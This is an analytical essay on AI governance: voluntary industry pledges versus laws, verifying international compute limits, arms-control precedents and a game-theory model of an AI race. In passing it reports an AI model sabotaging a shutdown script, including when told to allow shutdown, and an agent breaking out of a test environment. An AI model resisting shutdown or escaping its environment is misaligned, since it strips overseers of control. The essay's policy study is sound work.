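The laws do better than the promises on participation, because a company can't escape them by declining to sign. They also let officials demand evidence that companies would rather keep private. It is too early to say whether they do better at changing behaviour. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little evidence for comparing voluntary and compulsory rules on AI, and the main powers to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models have been in force for only four months.

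### Do pledges lead to laws or replace them?

Companies' promises have shaped the laws. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and that the ideas behind them informed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund also describe the company frameworks as a foundation for all three. Such promises let companies try out a rule before legislators make it compulsory. They also reduce opposition, since a company that already publishes a framework loses little when the law requires one and may be glad to see its rivals bound too. The 2023 promises were meant to last only until regulation arrived, and the White House is considering whether to give the new accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

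The argument against promises is that they give governments an excuse to wait. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration presented the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Three years after the first White House promises, Congress had still not replaced them with a general law on AI safety. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Companies that support regulation may also try to limit it. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have replaced significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's head of federal affairs replies that the draft put ideas the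 company had long promoted into legal language, and did not include everything it wanted to see in law.

The timing doesn't show how these promises affected legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of them were made, so Europe did not need them to start legislating. The United States collected promises first and has so far produced only state laws. But American politics had turned against regulation for other reasons, and Congress might have done no more without the promises.

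There is better evidence that promises influence what a law contains. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. A year later he signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish their plans and follow them. Many of the largest developers were already publishing such plans. The law made this practice a legal duty, so a company can no longer drop it at will, but it required little that the leading companies had not already offered.

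## Could international limits on AI hold if some refuse?

The European Union and California can regulate companies that sell AI to their residents, but they cannot stop a foreign government from training a dangerous model. An international agreement could try to, but none yet limits how powerful a model may be. People who take the dangers seriously disagree about whether such a limit would survive if some countries or companies refused it. They disagree partly about what inspectors could detect, but more about whether those who refused would gain a decisive advantage or mainly endanger themselves.

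### The case against limits

In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how hospitals, lenders and police forces use AI. He doubts that they can control who develops more powerful models, writing that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and measure uranium. Even biological weapons leave some traces, because a company that makes DNA to order can notice a request for a dangerous sequence. Koonin thinks AI leaves none, because a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and the main methods are public.

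Koonin also expects governments to keep a limit only while they have to sacrifice little. AI strengthens armies and intelligence services as well as economies, so the temptation to cheat would grow as models improved. Cheating is hard to hide in a country with open research and independent courts, while an authoritarian government could treat the limit as optional. The agreement would then mostly hold back the countries he would rather see in the lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required most countries to give up only nuclear weapons, but a limit on AI would also require them to give up better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields. He doubts that any elected government could defend that for long.

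The history of arms control supports much of this, since most of the treaties that states have kept required little of them. But the INF and START treaties led to deep cuts in nuclear forces, which inspectors confirmed. Koonin's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that AI gives inspectors nothing to look at.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants international rules on AI because it intends to break them. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would decide which rules applied to Chinese ones. They add that China is behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They infer China's intentions mainly from its conduct under trade agreements, which is relevant but doesn't show what China would do about a technology that might also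 threaten the Party.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, and access to chips over the internet, rather than seek a treaty. They cite estimates that the West could keep control of these supplies for five to ten years. They also show how badly current controls leak. A Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take such leaks as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but the leaks also weaken the policy they propose.

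### What a large training run reveals

Koonin is right about small models, but training the largest ones takes a great deal of equipment. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. Training Koonin's example, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. California's law applies to models starting at 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times as many.

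The table below converts operations into equipment, assuming that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip from 2023 achieves in practice.

| Training run | Operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koonin's example | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 | 3 megawatts |
| California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
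| Ten times the threshold | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

A company could rent 2,000 chips without attracting much attention. A site with 320,000 chips would use as much electricity as a large city's homes, and satellites could photograph it during construction. Newer chips do more work per watt, which lowers these figures, but the biggest training runs are still hard to hide.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations. National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large data centres to keep records that they couldn't secretly alter. A joint technical body would compare those records with the number of chips each country had and with other evidence, such as electricity use. If the figures didn't match, it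 could ask to visit.

A satellite can find a data centre but can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors need records of what the chips did. One proposal is for the chips to produce a signed record of their work. Cryptography could, in principle, let an inspector confirm that a training run stayed below the limit without seeing the model or its training data.

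Nobody has shown that this would work against a government that owns the building and can take the chips apart. A country could also build a secret cluster, or divide one run among several companies or countries so that each part stays below the threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, a problem Daley lists. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reports that the computing needed to reach a given score on one image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If language models improved at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a sixteenth as many in three years, the size of the 2,000-chip run in the table.

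A fixed threshold would therefore catch less and less, and governments would have to keep lowering it, which would bring more companies under inspection. Some newer models also become more capable by doing more computing when they answer a question, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Inspectors would have plenty to examine for now, but they would learn less from it over time unless governments updated the rules often.

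### What monitoring would expose

Inspecting data centres would involve the same trade-off between transparency and security that has blocked many arms agreements. The same cluster may train a commercial model one week and analyse intelligence the next. An inspector who checked how a cluster was used could learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even a bare list of completed runs might reveal how often a company experiments.

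Daley thinks better technology could make this worse. AI can help inspectors spot a forbidden run, but it can also help them draw conclusions from data that seemed harmless when they collected it, even years earlier. A country that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain. The rival's sceptics will then demand more access, which will make the first country more afraid of spying.

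In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests. No scientist could have proved how many inspections were enough, because that depended on how much doubt each government was willing to accept.

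Daley recommends designing monitoring so that the inspected country can check what the equipment collected and what left the site. He cites recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited tasks, but that work didn't test a nationwide system against a hostile government. He also wants experts from both sides to test the equipment together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban. Governments negotiating limits on AI don't have that long if developers keep releasing stronger models every few months.

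### Warning without a cap

The United States and China could also agree to monitor each other without limiting how powerful their models can be. Each would declare its largest training runs and let the other check those declarations. Daley calls this bargain weaker than a cap but useful, because it reduces the damage a surprise can do. A government that expects to see a rival's breakthrough coming has less reason to launch an emergency programme in response to a rumour.

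This would suit two countries that both expect to keep developing AI and don't believe that a short lead would last. Each would give up only some secrecy, so the arrangement would probably survive disputes that would end a cap. But Daley points out that a leading country that expected a permanent advantage would refuse, since a warning would give its rival time to respond. The country whose intentions most worry the others may therefore be the least willing to join.

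Even a willing leader would have to give warning early enough to matter. The dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk lasted six years, while the largest training runs take weeks or months. If inspectors discover a secret run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they can report it but can't undo it. The parties would need to agree beforehand how quickly a suspected country must answer and what would happen if it didn't. Daley suggests closer inspection or losing access to the other party's market.

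### A deal between two powers

The historian Niall Ferguson wants the United States and China to agree on arms control for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he argues that the AI race between them could start a war well before anyone builds a machine that escapes human control. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance", and Anthropic has urged American policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. Ferguson thinks China could reasonably fear a cyberattack it couldn't answer.

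Ferguson thinks China's most obvious way to forestall one is to take control of the sea around Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. It might not need to invade, since it could start collecting customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to stop it. He would rather the two governments limited their competition and used their joint lead to stop others from getting models as strong as Mythos, much as the nuclear powers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

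He acknowledges that the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss limits on missiles until it had caught up. But he thinks China needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. Dodge and Hochberg start from the same weakness but conclude that China would use the talks to slow its rival down. Both could be right about why China would negotiate. A country that is behind gains from limits on the leader whether or not it plans to comply itself, so its enthusiasm for talks is weak evidence of sincerity. Its attitude to monitoring would be better evidence, although an honest government with military secrets might resist inspectors too.

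Ferguson's plan also has a short deadline. Anthropic expected open-weight models, foreign programmes and other developers to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, a period that began in October 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked partly because building a bomb still takes years and rare materials, but two governments can't control an ability for long if dozens of companies are about to acquire it.

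The number of parties a deal needs depends on how AI affects the balance of power. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether highly capable AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the ability to cause destruction. An agreement between two great powers could achieve a lot if AI mostly changes the balance between such powers. But if it mostly spreads the means of destruction, much of the danger would remain even with perfect restraint in Washington and Beijing.

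### Narrow bans and common defences

Lamberth and Scharre think governments should give up on banning military AI in general and look for particular uses that they could ban and monitor. They argue that arms control depends on how much states want it and whether they can make it work. States tend to give up weapons that are horrible but not very useful, which is why they have banned chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons. States also need a clear rule and a way to see whether others are breaking it.

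Limits on AI weapons are hard to verify because a government can change a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors have gone. Lamberth and Scharre suggest several ways around this. Inspectors could leave devices behind that report any change to the software. Governments could limit things that outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones instead of only the "smart" ones. They could also agree on how unmanned warships should behave near other ships, whatever program controls them, or restrict the chips that AI depends on.

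Rules about a new technology can easily fail to cover what they were meant to prevent. Before the First World War, European powers outlawed poison gas in projectiles, so Germany released its chlorine at Ypres from canisters. The ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by forbidding all lasers designed to blind people, whatever their power or construction. It has held so far, but armies had little need for such lasers.

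Koonin supports some narrow agreements too, including bans on using AI to design biological or chemical weapons and on AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. These would be useful promises, but he calls them verifiable, which is hard to reconcile with his view that AI leaves nothing to inspect. Lamberth and Scharre note that a rival probably couldn't observe limits on AI inside a nuclear command system. Koonin's weapons-design example is more convincing. Governments could require companies that make DNA to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, and inspectors could place test orders to see whether they did. Inspectors could check compliance because the rule applies to the companies and not to the AI.

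*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach that doesn't require the agreement of those who refuse limits. The United States and its allies would prepare together for what the worst people and governments might do with the most advanced models. Government experts would test models for dangerous abilities with the companies' help, develop countermeasures, and watch for hostile programmes that differ from anything private companies are building. The Hoover Institution's summary of the plan describes three circles of cooperation: a core of allies, a wider group of AI producers, and other countries worried about the risks.

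Such a coalition would be worth having with or without a treaty, and it could start with whoever was willing. But defence may be harder than attack. Ferguson quotes the analyst Naveen Krishnan, who observes that an attacker needs to find one flaw while a defender has to find and fix them all. Zelikow and colleagues also want governments to prepare for AI that escapes human control. Allies could make their own models safer and harden their networks, but they can do little to stop a rival from losing control of its model.

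### Four refusers

If a great power refuses a limit, the others have few ways to force it to comply. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council, so neither can safely compel the other. The remaining threat is to resume the AI race. That can deter cheating only if the side that complied could still catch up, which is why early detection matters much more for AI than it did for battleships.

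A smaller state has less freedom because it almost certainly has to import its chips. Like South Korea and Taiwan when they gave up their nuclear programmes, it depends on countries that could cut it off. Koonin warns that an AI company could escape strict rules by moving abroad, but it would need chips and electricity wherever it went, and suppliers could refuse to deliver them. A state with a powerful protector, as North Korea had, would be harder to stop. Smaller states' cooperation also matters because chips pass through them. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going.

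Developers of open-weight models would be a serious problem for any limit, because they are close behind the leaders. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. Earlier gaps were longer, with open versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E taking 14 and 15 months to appear, according to Lamberth and Scharre. If the leading companies stopped and everyone else continued at the same pace, anyone could soon download a model as capable as theirs.

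The followers might not keep up that pace on their own. Dodge and Hochberg believe that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the output of Western models. If open-weight developers depend on the leaders in this way, a pause by the leaders would slow them down too, though nobody knows by how much. The gap also covers only publicly released models, and the leading companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

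A limit that exempted open-weight developers would do little, but governments can regulate them. Training a strong open-weight model still takes a large data centre, and companies such as China's Moonshot have to obey their own country's laws. Any limit without China would therefore leave out Moonshot and DeepSeek. It is best to act before a model is released, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The Hoover summary argues that governments must at least be able to test such models independently before release.

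An agreement on training would not stop criminals who download a finished model. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so they would never cross a computing threshold, and they can remove the model's safeguards. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude for spying. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in attacks on about thirty targets, and roughly four of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic could see this activity on its own systems, but no company can watch what someone does with a downloaded model.

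An international limit could still help against criminals by delaying their access to models they will eventually get, but only if defenders use the extra time. Anthropic, for example, gave more than fifty large organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Once criminals have the models, police, software companies and laboratories will have to limit the harm, as they do with other tools that criminals can buy.

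### Limits the developers propose

Some leading AI companies now say they want common limits. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international body that could slow AI development, a few days after Anthropic called for the option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

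They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as a shared measure for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Suppose a model predicts a three-word sentence one word at a time, and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4 (the cube root of 1/64). Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so the model scores 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower score means better prediction.

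Perplexity can reveal progress that a limit on computing would miss, because a model's perplexity falls when its developer finds a more efficient way to train, even if the developer uses no more chips. A researcher at METR, a group that tests AI models, made this point in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, a mild version of the problem that governments have with inspectors.

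Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with his own company's figures and an offer to work together. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. A developer could stop the first stage just short of the limit and put all its extra effort into the second, and Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to push companies to do this. When the SALT agreements limited missile launchers, the superpowers similarly put more warheads on each missile.

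Kaplan's objection is a reason to combine several measures rather than give up on limits. The larger gap in the proposal is that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They argue that rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. As an example of what a careful company gives up, they cite OpenAI's decision in September to stop training and testing its strongest models for a time, after an agent broke out of a test environment. The pause shows that a company may stop for a while when its own system alarms it, but not that competitors would stop for the same reason.

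### Danger to the builder or decisive advantage

Much of this dispute depends on what governments believe would happen to whoever built the most powerful AI. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that this shared instinct might make cooperation possible where formal rules fail. A country might hold back for its own sake if uncontrolled AI endangers its builder, just as people in Alcoholics Anonymous stop drinking for their own sake. But a country that holds back alone may lose everything if the builder gains a decisive advantage.

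An example with invented numbers shows how much these beliefs matter. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. As in the arms dilemma, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that races alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. Suppose also that each country that races has some chance of losing control of its AI, which would leave both countries with −10. In the last case below, a country that races alone and keeps control gets 20 instead of 5, and its rival gets −8 instead of 0.

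| What a country believes | Rival holds back: hold back / race | Rival races: hold back / race | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk, modest advantage | 3 / 4.25 | −0.5 / −0.1 | Race |
| 20% risk, modest advantage | 3 / 2 | −2 / −3 | Hold back |
| 20% risk, decisive advantage | 3 / 14 | −8.4 / −3 | Race |

When the advantage is modest, raising the risk from 5 to 20 per cent is enough to make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, even without a treaty or inspectors. But unlike a sober member of Alcoholics Anonymous, a country that holds back still suffers if its rival races, because its expected result falls from 3 to −2. It therefore has good reason to try to stop its rival, even though it wouldn't race itself.

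When the advantage is decisive, the same 20 per cent risk no longer prevents a race. With these numbers, a country would prefer to hold back only if the risk exceeded 57 per cent when its rival was also holding back, or 82 per cent when its rival was racing. Between those figures, each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, so monitoring could do the most good there.

Koonin, like Dodge and Hochberg, emphasises the advantage, while Altman and Brockman emphasise the danger. The evidence doesn't settle which matters more, and some of it weakens the case of the people who cite it. Dodge and Hochberg recommend going as fast as possible, yet they describe a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. The test was contrived and the model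 is now old, but if such behaviour carried over to far more powerful systems, racing would be riskier for the United States as well as China.

Governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose the United States puts it at 20 per cent and China at 5, and both expect only a modest advantage. The United States holds back and China races. American officials could show China their evidence of the danger, or they could offer a reward or threaten a penalty worth more than 1.25, the amount China expects to gain by racing while the United States holds back. If China expected a decisive advantage and agreed that the risk was 20 per cent, the reward or penalty would have to be worth more than 11.
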